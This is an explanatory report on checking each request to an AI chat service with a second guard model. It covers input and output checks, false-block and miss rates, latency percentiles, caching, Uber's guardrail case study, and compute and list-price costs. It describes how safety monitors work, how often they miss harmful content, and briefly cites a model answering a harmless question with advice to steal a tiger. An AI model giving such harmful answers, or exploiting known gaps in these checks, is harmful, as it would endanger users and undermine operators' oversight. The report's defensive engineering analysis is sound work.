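# Checking every request with a second model: latency, cost and transparency

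## What a model-based safety check does to a request

A model-based safety check is a step in an AI service where a guard model checks whether the work of the main model, which answers the user, may go ahead. The guard model is used only for this purpose. It can check the request before the main model answers (an input check) or check the answer before or while the user reads it (an output check), and many services do both. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, so the guard model adds a second layer of protection. Most requests are harmless but are still checked, so ordinary users' requests take somewhat longer, use more computing and are occasionally refused by mistake.

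### One request with no check

A hypothetical chat service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The input includes the service's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation, so the user may have typed only a line or two of it. The main model has 100 billion active parameters, the learned numbers used to produce each token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 200 billion operations per token here.

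*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a request into scheduling, prefill and decoding. During scheduling, the request waits for room on the processors. In prefill, the service cuts the input text into tokens and the model processes all 2,000 of them in parallel. The model stores intermediate results in the KV cache, so at each later step it has to compute them only for the newest token (*LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution*, 2026). Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, the model generates the remaining tokens one at a time, using each as input for the next.

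The wait from sending the request to receiving that first token is the time to first token. In this service it is 600 ms. Each further token takes 20 ms, so the full answer takes

600 ms + 500 × 20 ms = 10,600 ms, or about 10.6 seconds.

Reading (prefill) takes at most 0.3 ms per token, while writing (decoding) takes 20 ms. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two stages use the hardware. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy by processing many tokens at once, whereas each decoding step has to fetch the whole model from memory to produce a single token. A guard model that reads a long conversation and writes a one-word verdict can therefore be quick, but one that first writes a paragraph of reasoning takes another 20 ms for each token of that reasoning.

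Lian and colleagues put the usual targets for chat at 500 ms to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 ms for each one after it, so the baseline's 600 ms is ordinary and its 20 ms is fast. Its 500-token answer is fairly long. In a 2024 trace of conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud, summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, the median request had 928 input tokens and 41 output tokens, and 1% of answers exceeded 694 tokens. At the baseline's speeds, a 41-token answer would finish in about 1.4 seconds, so a fixed delay from a check would be far easier to notice than in an answer that takes ten seconds.

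Latency, or delay, also varies between requests, so engineers report it as percentiles. Half of all calls stay under the median, 90 per cent under the P90 and 99 per cent under the P99. If the P99 time to first token were 2 seconds, 10,000 of the day's million requests would wait longer than that. Part of the variation comes from other people's requests. A million requests a day is about 12 a second on average, and at 10.6 seconds each, some 120 answers are in progress at any moment. *VPP* (2026) points out that a long prompt can occupy the processors for an extended period and delay the requests beside it. A guard model that shares those processors adds its own input processing to the queue.

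### The same request with two checks

In the simplest arrangement, the request goes through the guard model before the main model. The guard has its own queue, prefill and decoding phase. Its input is usually longer than the main model's because it includes the guard's instructions and perhaps a written policy as well as the conversation. The guard cannot reuse the main model's KV cache, because one model's intermediate results are of no use to a different model. If the guard allows the request, the main model starts on its 600 ms. Otherwise, the service avoids the computation the main model would have used to answer, and either refuses the request or sends it to a different, usually less capable model, which is known as fallback.

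The output check begins once the main model has written its answer. The guard processes about 2,500 tokens, most of them for the second time, and returns another verdict. Let *a* be the time the input check takes and *b* the time the output check takes, and suppose the service holds the answer back until the guard has checked all of it.

| Event | No check | Both checks, answer held back |
|---|---|---|
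| Main model receives the request | 0 s | *a* |
| Main model produces its first token | 0.6 s | *a* + 0.6 s |
| Main model finishes | 10.6 s | *a* + 10.6 s |
| User sees the first word | 0.6 s | *a* + 10.6 s + *b* |
| User has the whole answer | 10.6 s | *a* + 10.6 s + *b* |

The fourth row is the most worrying case. Even if the guard took no time, the user would look at an empty screen for ten seconds longer because the service waits for the end of the answer. Many services therefore judge the answer while it streams. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, explains that a block can arrive before any output or mid-stream. After a mid-stream block, the user keeps the partial answer and, if the developer has configured fallback, a second model continues from where the first stopped.

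The guard needs to check the answer as well as the question, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model replies that he should go to the zoo and steal one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) offers some measured support for running both checks. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 87.7 per cent of harmful prompts and 89.7 per cent of harmful answers, and 94.8 per cent overall. The overall figure is presumably the highest because one check often catches what the other misses. For cybersecurity the three figures were 74.9, 79.8 and 80.6 per cent, so checking the prompt as well added very little to checking the answer alone.

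Some services check only the input or only the output. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in the images users send to Anthropic's models but does not check the models' outputs. It runs separately from Anthropic's own filters, so both companies check any request that contains an image.

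*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid the second reading, in which Anthropic's main model assesses each conversation right after responding. The conversation is still in the KV cache, so the model only has to process a short instruction and generate a few tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The assessment comes after the response and includes a priority score for human review, so the method as described does not replace a check that runs before the user receives the answer.

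### Two ways to be wrong

A false block occurs when the check stops something harmless, as when a patient asks what a blood test result means and gets a refusal. A miss occurs when the check lets something harmful through, as when a user asks for help in threatening a neighbour and the main model writes the letter. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define the two rates as conditional probabilities:

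- false-block rate = P(check rejects | content is safe)
- miss rate = P(check accepts | content is harmful)

The two rates have very different denominators because harmful requests are much rarer than harmless ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 0.04 per cent of prompts sampled from OpenAI's users included self-harm and 0.017 per cent included hateful content involving threats. In a service with a million requests a day, that would be 400 and 170 requests. A guard with a false-block rate of 1 per cent would stop nearly 10,000 harmless requests on the same day. Even if it caught all 400 self-harm prompts, it would block about 25 harmless requests for each one.

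Kumar and colleagues argue that no check can reduce misses without causing more false blocks, longer delays or less useful answers. This trade-off is nearly inevitable within a single guard model, since a stricter setting blocks more harmful and harmless requests alike. It is less certain when one guard model replaces another. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten set of rules and a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests, while the classifier still generally triggered on harmful content.

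### Three kinds of check on one request

Suppose a user writes: "In my crime novel the blackmailer leaves a note that reads 'I will kill you'. Make it more frightening." The request is harmless, so a check should let it pass.

A word list is the simplest rule-based filter, a check that blocks any request meeting a written condition. It runs in a tiny fraction of a millisecond, and anybody can see afterwards which word was responsible. But a list that includes "kill" blocks both the novelist and a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process, and it passes a real threat that contains no listed word. The operator can add exceptions, but each exception is one more pattern of words, and harm seldom lies in individual words. For example, Markov and colleagues built training sentences on templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which is harmless when the subject is "black blanket" but hateful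 when it is an ethnic group, even though neither the group's name nor "is selfish" would belong on a word list.

A small trained classifier learns such combinations from labelled examples. It scores the text for each of a fixed set of categories, eight in OpenAI's case, and the service blocks anything above a chosen score. How it would treat the novelist depends on its training data. Under OpenAI's scheme "I will kill you" counts as violence, though Markov and colleagues concede that the same sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. Classifiers of this kind can also learn false associations. Early versions of OpenAI's marked the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team added 69,000 synthetic examples, which raised the average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale where 1 is perfect, an improvement but still far from reliable. To redraw a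 category, an operator has to label new examples and train the classifier again.

The remaining option is a language model that receives a written policy. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, takes a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, and the required output format. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and lists the violated categories after "unsafe". The service can also use the probability of that first token as a score. To teach the model to follow the policy it was given, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated categories from a training example and changed the correct verdict to "safe". An operator whose customers include novelists could add a sentence to the policy permitting threats between fictional characters and test the change the same day.

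Llama Guard, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter model that rereads the policy and conversation on every call. According to Kumar and colleagues, checks by language models are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers. The model's verdict can also be wrong, and it can't be traced to a matching word, as a word list's verdict can. Services accept these drawbacks because word lists fail to account for a sentence's meaning and context, which decide most doubtful cases.

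### From keyword filters to a check on every request

Online platforms used keyword filters, the oldest of these tools, long before chatbots existed. OpenAI described its trained moderation classifier in August 2022. Llama Guard followed in December 2023. Inan and colleagues argued that it was needed because the available moderation services did not distinguish the user's words from the assistant's, enforced one fixed policy, could not be retrained by customers, and ran on small models. By late 2026, model-based checks were routine at the leading companies. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every user request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the company's most capable generally available models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same practice for Opus 5 and 5.5. In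 both cases, the classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

OpenAI likewise scans messages in all conversations with its GPT-6 Astra model. A fast classifier checks whether the content relates to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. Most messages get only this check, and a slower model that reasons about the policy examines the ones the classifier flags.

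## Measuring the delay and setting a latency budget

In the timeline of the checked request, *a* and *b* stood for the delays of the input check and the output check. To give them values, an operator has to know which waits a guard call includes, how slow calls differ from the typical one, and how much delay users will accept.

### Where the time in a guard call goes

The delay of one guard call is the sum of four parts:

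network time + queueing time + prefill time + decoding time

Network time is the time data takes to travel from the application to the guard's server and back. A request to the main model also goes through the other three stages.

The model's own computation can be a small share of the delay. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) breaks down an 89 ms call in a system that runs a quick classifier on an ordinary processor and uses an AI accelerator when the classifier is unsure. The quick classifier took 39 ms, handing the query over took 29 ms, and the computation on the accelerator took 22 ms, so a faster accelerator could have cut the delay by at most a quarter. These figures are rough because only 7 of the 130 test queries reached the accelerator.

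A guard that answers with a single token does almost no decoding, because the token produced at the end of prefill is the verdict. *PrefillOnly* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for tasks such as recommendation and data labelling. The developer gives the server a list of permitted answers, such as "Yes" and "No", and the server returns a probability for each. These probabilities can be used as scores, like the probability of Llama Guard's first token.

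Because the output length never varies, the server can predict how long each job will take. Du and colleagues built a serving engine that runs the shortest waiting job first and saves some memory. It handled up to four times as many requests a second without raising the average or P99 latency. They advise running such jobs on separate processors from a chat model, because sharing processors would slow the chat model's answers.

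How much time a longer verdict adds depends on the server. With an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100 processor, Du and colleagues found that generating 256 output tokens took only 1.5 times as long as generating one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a far wider gap, in which a guard that returns only a label took 68 ms and a reasoning guard that writes about 238 tokens took about 10 seconds. At the running example's 20 ms per token, 238 tokens would take 4.8 seconds.

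Simple arithmetic gives a lower limit for prefill. Suppose the guard has 8 billion parameters and reads a 1,000-token policy followed by the 2,000-token request. At two operations per parameter per token, that makes

2 × 8 billion × 3,000 = 48 trillion operations.

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so this prefill takes at least 24 ms. The actual time will be longer because no server runs at its peak and the estimate leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention's computation grows with the square of the input length. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that a 32,000-token prompt needs four times the computation of a 16,000-token one.

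Liu advises engineers to calculate such a floor before tuning anything, and to stop tuning once the measured time is within 1.3 times the floor. The factor of 1.3 is a rule of thumb that has not been systematically tested. Liu developed the method mainly for decoding, but it also works well for guards. In this example, a 30 ms call would be close to the floor, and only a smaller model or a shorter input could make it much faster. If the call took 200 ms, the operator should check the queue and the network first.

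### Caching the policy text

With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache for the guard's fixed instructions and policy between calls and starts computing at the first token that differs. In the example, the server no longer has to process 1,000 of the 3,000 tokens, which lowers the latency floor from 24 to 16 ms. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, in the documentation for the open-source serving software vLLM, notes that caching shortens only prefill and doesn't help when the server spends most of its time generating output. Guards that output a single token are therefore close to the ideal case for caching.

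The fixed policy has to come before the conversation in the prompt, because vLLM identifies each cached block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it. If a developer puts the current time or the customer's name at the top, every prompt becomes unique and the saving disappears. The cached conversation can also be reused if one guard model performs both checks and its prompt names the party to judge only after the conversation. The output check can then start where the input check stopped and process about 500 new tokens instead of 2,500, provided that the call reaches a server that still holds the cache.

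The length of the fixed text also distorts comparisons between guards. *Protect* (2025) timed several open-source guard models on one H100, with output capped at two tokens, and attributes the differences in speed mainly to the length of each model's prompt template. A guard may look slow in a published table because its policy is long, and caching would avoid much of the time spent processing that policy.

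### Uber's 100-millisecond budget

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) is Uber's unusually full account of a guard built to a latency target. The guard keeps the company's customer-facing assistants to their own jobs. It blocks attacks and can also block harmless but off-topic requests, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant. The request has to wait for both the input check and the output check to finish. The team allowed each guard call a fixed fraction of the application's processing time, which gave a P90 target of under 100 ms per call.

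The team first compared several designs, including matching requests to stored examples and fine-tuning a classifier. It chose a language model that reads a written list of each assistant's permitted and forbidden tasks, because the same model can serve a new assistant without retraining. Network and serving overhead kept models behind the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs from consistently meeting the 100 ms latency target, so the team turned to open-weight models on Uber's own servers. It tested five from Alibaba's Qwen family on three sets of harmless requests, one set of off-topic requests and one set of attacks.

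| Model | Median latency | Harmless requests approved | Off-topic requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 1% | 7% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the fastest, but it blocked between a third and a half of the harmless requests, which no customer service could accept. The deployed model has 30 billion parameters but was faster than the models with 7 and 8 billion. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into many groups and uses only a few groups, about 3 billion parameters in total, for each token.

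To stay within its latency budget, Uber accepted more missed attacks. On the test in the table, Qwen3-VL-30B let through 7 per cent of the attacks, while the deployed model let through 15 per cent but was 55 ms faster and made slightly fewer false blocks. This seems a sensible trade-off for an assistant that books rides, but a service worried about biological weapons might well accept the extra 55 ms. In production, Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1 per cent and a miss rate below 2 per cent across various assistants.

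The team used three features of its traffic to serve the model quickly. The verdict is one token. A fixed preamble of instructions and policy makes up about 93 per cent of all input tokens, and a router sends each call to a machine that is likely to have the preamble cached. Prompts longer than 4,096 tokens make up 2.1 per cent of production traffic, and the system rejects them before they reach the GPU, the processor that runs the model.

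In a load test of 5 to 50 calls a second on a single accelerator, the median latency stayed between 19 and 25 ms and the P90 between 57 and 61 ms. The P99 rose from 77 ms at the lightest load to 104 ms at the heaviest, passing 100 ms at 30 calls a second, even though the accelerator was never more than 65 per cent busy.

These medians are well below the 95 ms that the same model needed in the selection test, and neither the main text nor the appendix directly explains the difference. The load test leaves out application and network overhead. Pal and colleagues also say that their new serving system cut latency by about 30 per cent, which would reduce 95 ms to about 67 ms. Overhead, or some other difference in the set-up, would have to account for the remaining 40 ms or more. For an operator planning a similar guard, 95 ms is probably the safer estimate of latency in the application.

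Uber's results would not apply unchanged to the running example. At 12 requests a second and two checks each, the service makes about 23 guard calls a second on average, which is within the range where Uber's P99 stayed below 100 ms. An evening peak at twice the average would exceed that range. Uber's prompts are also short, with 85.7 per cent under 1,000 tokens. With a 1,000-token policy and 2,000 tokens of conversation, the preamble would be a third of the input instead of 93 per cent, and the guard would have far more new text to process.

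The length limit improves the latency percentiles partly because it excludes the prompts that would take longest from the measurement. In a service with a million requests a day, a limit that rejects 2.1 per cent of them would turn away 21,000 a day, about twice as many as a guard with a 1 per cent false-block rate would block by mistake.

### Averages and rare slow calls

*Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a commercial guard, gives a mean latency of 104 ms, but hardly any request takes 104 ms because the mean falls between two groups. About 90 per cent of requests need only a first stage, so the median is 53 ms and the P90 is 60 ms. The rest go through a second analysis, which raises the P95 to 571 ms. These figures assume warm servers and exclude bursts in the queue and delays between data centres.

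If two such checks ran in a row and each were slow independently of the other, both would be fast for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of requests. The remaining 19 per cent would wait more than half a second, so the P90 of the pair would be around 600 ms, although each check alone has a P90 of 60 ms. Percentiles, unlike means, can't be added from one check to the next, so an operator has to measure the combined delay directly.

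The same reasoning applies to rarer delays. If each of *n* independent checks is slow on 1 per cent of calls, the probability that none is slow for a given request is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

- With two checks this is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent, or 19,900 of the day's million requests.
- With five checks it is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.90 per cent, or about 49,000 requests.

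Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google made this argument for large web services in *The Tail at Scale* (2013). In their example, a request needs answers from 100 servers, each slow one time in a hundred, and 63 per cent of requests end up slow. The servers work in parallel, but the request still waits for the slowest one. To keep slow requests at 1 per cent with five checks, each check may be slow on only 0.2 per cent of calls, so the operator needs to know each check's P99.8 rather than just its P99.

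Real checks are seldom independent, because a long prompt slows every guard that reads it and a busy processor slows every guard that shares it. In the Azure conversation trace that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the P99 prompt had 6,683 tokens, about seven times the median. Fewer requests therefore meet a slow check than the formula predicts, but the affected requests meet several at once.

Dean and Barroso also describe hedged requests as a remedy. If a server has not responded within its usual P95 time, the application sends a copy of the request to a second server and uses whichever response arrives first. This adds about 5 per cent to the load. In one Google benchmark, sending the copy after 10 ms cut P99.9 latency from 1,800 to 74 ms with 2 per cent more requests. Hedging suits guard calls because any server running the guard model can give the verdict. It helps when a call is slow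 because the server is busy, but not when the prompt is so long that it would be slow on any server.

Slow calls accumulate most easily when different people add checks at different times. *The Guardrail Tax*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes services where each new check had a good reason but nobody was responsible for the total delay. It recommends setting one latency budget for all checks and adding a new check only if it fits. The post gives no sources for its figures, but the arithmetic above supports a shared budget.

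### How much delay users notice

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reviews older interface design guidelines, which set limits of about 0.1 seconds for a response to feel instant, 1 second to keep a train of thought unbroken and 10 seconds to hold attention. Chatbots have loosened these expectations. In the paper's own experiment, 240 people worked on writing or advice tasks with a chatbot whose first token arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. About 27 per cent of the 2-second group reported noticing a delay, compared with 66 per cent of the 9-second group and 82 per cent of the 20-second group. The wait had no detectable effect on the number of prompts people sent.

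The participants rated the fastest answers as slightly less thoughtful, at 5.76 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds. Of those who noticed a delay, 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 7 per cent described it as frustrating or disruptive. These results are weak evidence that users will accept a slow service, because the participants were paid to finish their tasks, could not switch to a competitor, and each experienced only one level of delay. The experiment also tested no delay shorter than 2 seconds, so it cannot show whether anyone would notice another 100 ms.

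Delays look worse for operators in data from people who were free to leave. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two chatbots. Slow answers tend to be long answers to hard questions. To separate the effect of the wait from that of the content, the study adjusted for answer length and also used days when a provider was congested, which slowed all its answers for reasons unrelated to the visitor. When the wait doubled, the chance of a follow-up question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23 per cent.

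Most of that loss came from very long waits. In the fastest eight tenths of conversations, with median waits from 10 to 40 seconds, the follow-up rate barely changed. It was 3.6 points lower in the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds. In 4.4 million replies from ordinary ChatGPT use, with a median wait of 6 seconds, Chen and colleagues again found that slower replies made people less likely to continue, but most of the drop came between the fastest tenth and the second fastest. The two results conflict on whether small delays matter. Both concern the time to the last word, whereas Tan and colleagues varied the time to the first word.

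Two checks of 100 ms lengthen the running example's answer from 10.6 to 10.8 seconds, or about 2 per cent. If Chen and colleagues' average effect held for such a small change, the chance of another message would fall by roughly 0.03 percentage points, or about 300 messages per million answers. A guard with a 1 per cent false-block rate would stop far more, nearly 10,000 harmless requests per million. On this evidence, an operator of a text chat should usually accept an extra 100 ms if it noticeably lowers the false-block rate. The same reasoning does not extend to a reasoning guard that adds ten seconds, because that nearly doubles the wait.

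Users may rate an answer lower when it appears all at once. The compar:IA site sometimes reused a stored answer to a repeated question and displayed it within a fraction of a second instead of streaming a new one. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57 per cent of decisive votes when it streamed and 29 per cent when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the text superficial or incorrect more often when it didn't stream. A service that holds back an answer for the output check and then shows it as one block could get lower ratings for the same reason, though the evidence comes from answers that appeared almost immediately rather than after a delay.

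The latency budget is smaller for spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to characters in virtual reality who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The experience became worse above 4 seconds. A thinking gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" made the wait feel shorter, but a loading icon with a sound did not significantly help.

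Designers of voice services aim for much less than 4 seconds. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets a target of about 1 second until the user hears a reply. Speech recognition takes 150 to 300 ms of that and speech synthesis 100 to 200 ms, which leaves about 500 ms for the language model's median time to first token. A 100 ms input check would use a fifth of that 500 ms.

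For text, the same 100 ms is small compared with the differences in waiting time that users already experience. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured median waits of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds for the first characters of a streamed reply, depending mainly on the model and provider. In the running example, a 100 ms input check raises the time to first token from 600 to 700 ms. This increases the wait for the first word by 17 per cent but the wait for the whole answer by only about 1 per cent, so a percentage budget needs to be tied to one or the other. For this service, a reasonable starting point would be a P90 of 100 ms for the input check and a P99 limit on the combined delay of all checks. Running the input check in parallel with the main model can hide part of the delay, and a timeout can cap the worst cases.

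### What to measure before and after adding a check

The operator should take the same measurements with the check off and on, and record the median, P90 and P99 of each.

| Measurement | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Time to first token, as the user sees it | The delay from the input check, and from any output check that holds back the start |
| Total time to the last token | The combined delay of all checks |
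| Time between output tokens | Whether the guard and the main model compete for the same processors |
| Guard call, split into network, queue, prefill and decoding | Which part to shorten first |

These numbers are meaningful only if the test load is realistic. Liu asks for open-loop load, in which the test program sends requests on a schedule whether or not earlier ones have finished, as real users do. Many test programs wait for each answer before sending the next request. With 120 simulated users and answers that take 10.6 seconds, such a program sends about 11 requests a second. If a new check doubled the time to 21.2 seconds, the program would send fewer than 6, and the results would understate how overloaded the system is.

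Test inputs should have the same mix of lengths as the service's own traffic, including its rare very long conversations. Liu also recommends discarding the first minutes of a run, when memory is still empty and the cache finds a match unusually often. Repeatedly replaying a small set of test conversations causes a similar error, because the server soon caches whole conversations and not just the policy.

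Blocked requests need a separate count. When the input check stops a request after 100 ms, the system skips the 10.6 seconds it would take to answer, so a guard that blocks more requests can lower the average total time. The comparison should cover only requests that received a full answer, with blocks, length rejections and timeouts reported alongside it. It also needs enough requests, because in a test of 1,000 only ten are slower than the P99, and one brief fault on one server can cause all ten.

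## Working out the compute and the bill

An operator has to measure the delay of a guard call but can calculate most of the compute it uses in advance, from the guard model's size and the number of tokens it reads. Converting that compute into dollars is harder because some operations cost more than others and cloud companies bill for checks in their own units.

### Counting the operations

A forward pass is one run of a model over a token, whether the model is reading that token or writing it. It takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. The rule of thumb is therefore

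operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

For the main model in the running example, this gives

2 × 100 billion × (2,000 + 500) = 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per request.

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) applies the same rule to GPT-4o, also assuming 100 billion active parameters and a 500-token answer, and gets 10¹⁴ operations. That estimate is for a short typed question, whose input adds very little to the total. In the running example, the 2,000 input tokens account for four fifths of the operations.

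Now add a guard with 8 billion parameters that returns a one-token verdict.

| Work | Tokens | Operations | Share of the main model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 2,500 | 5.00 × 10¹⁴ | 100% |
| Input check | 2,000 | 0.32 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4% |
| Output check | 2,500 | 0.40 × 10¹⁴ | 8.0% |
| Uncached 1,000-token policy, input check | 1,000 | 0.16 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2% |
| Uncached 1,000-token policy, output check | 1,000 | 0.16 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2% |

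The two checks add 14.4 per cent if the server caches the policy and 20.8 per cent if it doesn't. For any other service, the added share is

(guard parameters ÷ main-model parameters) × (tokens the guard processes ÷ tokens the main model processes).

With an uncached policy, the 8-billion-parameter guard adds 0.08 × 2.6, or about 21 per cent, to the compute in this example. A guard with 3 billion active parameters, like Uber's, would add 7.8 per cent on the same text. The percentage is higher for short conversations because the policy stays the same length. With the median lengths from the Azure trace, 928 tokens in and 41 out, the 8-billion-parameter guard would add 32 per cent.

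The rule of thumb leaves out attention. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) gives a fuller formula, which adds 4 × layers × width × tokens² to the prefill, where the width is the number of values the model keeps for each token. For a guard with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention adds about 10 per cent at 3,000 tokens, which is small enough to leave out of an estimate. At about 30,000 tokens, it doubles the total, so a service whose users upload long documents needs the fuller formula for both models.

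### From operations to processor time

Operations differ in cost because each decoding step has to fetch the whole model from memory. One fetch serves every request in the batch, the group of requests that the processor is handling together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes the time for a step on a single processor to be the longer of two times:

- time to fetch the parameters = size of the parameters in bytes ÷ memory speed
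- time to do the arithmetic = 2 × parameters × requests in the batch ÷ arithmetic speed

The two are equal at a batch of about 300 requests, using Erdil's figures for an H100. Below that, the arithmetic units wait for memory, and each token costs more without arriving any sooner. The running example has about 120 answers in progress on average. Even if one group of processors served all of them, its arithmetic units would be busy at most 40 per cent of the time. In prefill, every input token acts like another member of the batch, so a single 2,000-token request can keep the arithmetic units busy.

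Epoch AI estimates that hardware serving language models runs at roughly 10 per cent of peak utilisation overall, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training. It bases this partly on prices. At full utilisation, renting processors for a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, would have cost about 22 cents, but hosting companies charged an average of $3.50 for a million output tokens. Competition probably kept their margins low, so most of the gap is likely due to unused processor capacity.

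If prefill reaches 40 per cent of peak, as training does, and decoding reaches 10 per cent, one decoding operation takes as much processor time as four prefill operations. Decoding then accounts for a fifth of the main model's operations but half of its processor time. The guard does almost only prefill, so its operations, which are 20.8 per cent of the main model's, take about 13 per cent of the main model's processor time.

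A reasoning guard loses some of this advantage. If each check writes 238 tokens of reasoning, as in the timing study mentioned earlier, this adds only 1.5 per cent to the main model's operations but nearly 4 per cent to its processor time.

### Hardware for the busiest hour

An operator who hosts the guard has to rent enough processors for the evening peak and pay for them all night. With an uncached policy, the guard processes 6,500 tokens per request, which takes 1.04 × 10²⁰ operations a day, or an average of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ a second. An H100 at 40 per cent of its 8-bit peak performs about 0.8 × 10¹⁵ a second, so the average load fills one and a half processors. A peak at twice the average needs slightly more than three, so the operator rents four. At $2 an hour each, the rental price Erdil assumed in 2025, they cost $192 a day, and about 60 per cent of that pays for idle capacity. The main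 model has the same daily peak, but it runs on a large fleet, where rounding up to a whole processor matters much less.

Caching both the policy and the conversation saves significant money because the guard then processes about 2,500 new tokens per request, which two processors can handle.

The guard also needs memory. At one byte per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter guard takes 8 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. If it shares processors with the main model, it leaves less memory for the KV cache, so the main model can serve fewer conversations at once. A mixture-of-experts guard needs room for all its parameters, including those it isn't using, so Uber's would occupy 30 gigabytes at the same precision.

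### The bill at list prices

Using providers' list prices adds further distortions. Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of 13 November 2026, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, used here as the main model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a million requests a day cost $4,000 for input and $5,000 for output, a total of $9,000 a day. Anthropic does not publish the model's size, so its price is only a stand-in for that of a main model with 100 billion active parameters.

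This estimate uses gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as the hosted guard. OpenAI released this open-weight reasoning model in October 2025 to judge text against a policy the developer supplies. On 6 August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the price list for Amazon's AI hosting service, gave its price as $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens in US regions. The two checks together use 6,500 input tokens per request, which costs $455 a day. Each check also produces 238 tokens of reasoning, which adds $95 and brings the daily total to $550. The same calls would cost about $860 a day in London, and the Priority tier costs 75 per cent more than the standard one.

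AWS also sells a ready-made service, Bedrock Guardrails, priced per text unit of up to 1,000 characters. On the same date, its content filters, which look for harmful material, cost $0.15 per 1,000 units. At roughly four characters per token, the 2,000-token request makes 8 units and the answer makes 2. That comes to 10 million units a day, or $1,500. Most other filters cost extra. Also blocking forbidden topics and detecting personal information would bring the bill to $4,000 a day, or 44 per cent of the main model's.

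AWS rounds each text up to a whole text unit, so a 100-character question costs as much as a 1,000-character one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80 per cent price cut for content filters in December 2024. At the old price, the same traffic would have cost $7,500 a day.

Google Cloud charges by the token for its equivalent, Model Armor. On 29 August 2026, the first 2 million tokens each month were free and each further million cost $0.10. The running example would use up the free allowance in a little over a minute. If Google counts the request and the answer once each, the bill would be about $250 a day.

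| Item | Quantity a day | Cost a day | Share of the main model's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (main model) | 2 billion tokens in, 500 million out | $9,000 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, both checks | 6.5 billion tokens in, 476 million out | $550 | 6% |
| Bedrock Guardrails, content filters only | 10 million text units | $1,500 | 17% |
| Model Armor | 2.5 billion tokens | $250 | 3% |

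The prices don't measure how well each service works, and the services do different jobs. Only gpt-oss-safeguard applies the operator's full written policy.

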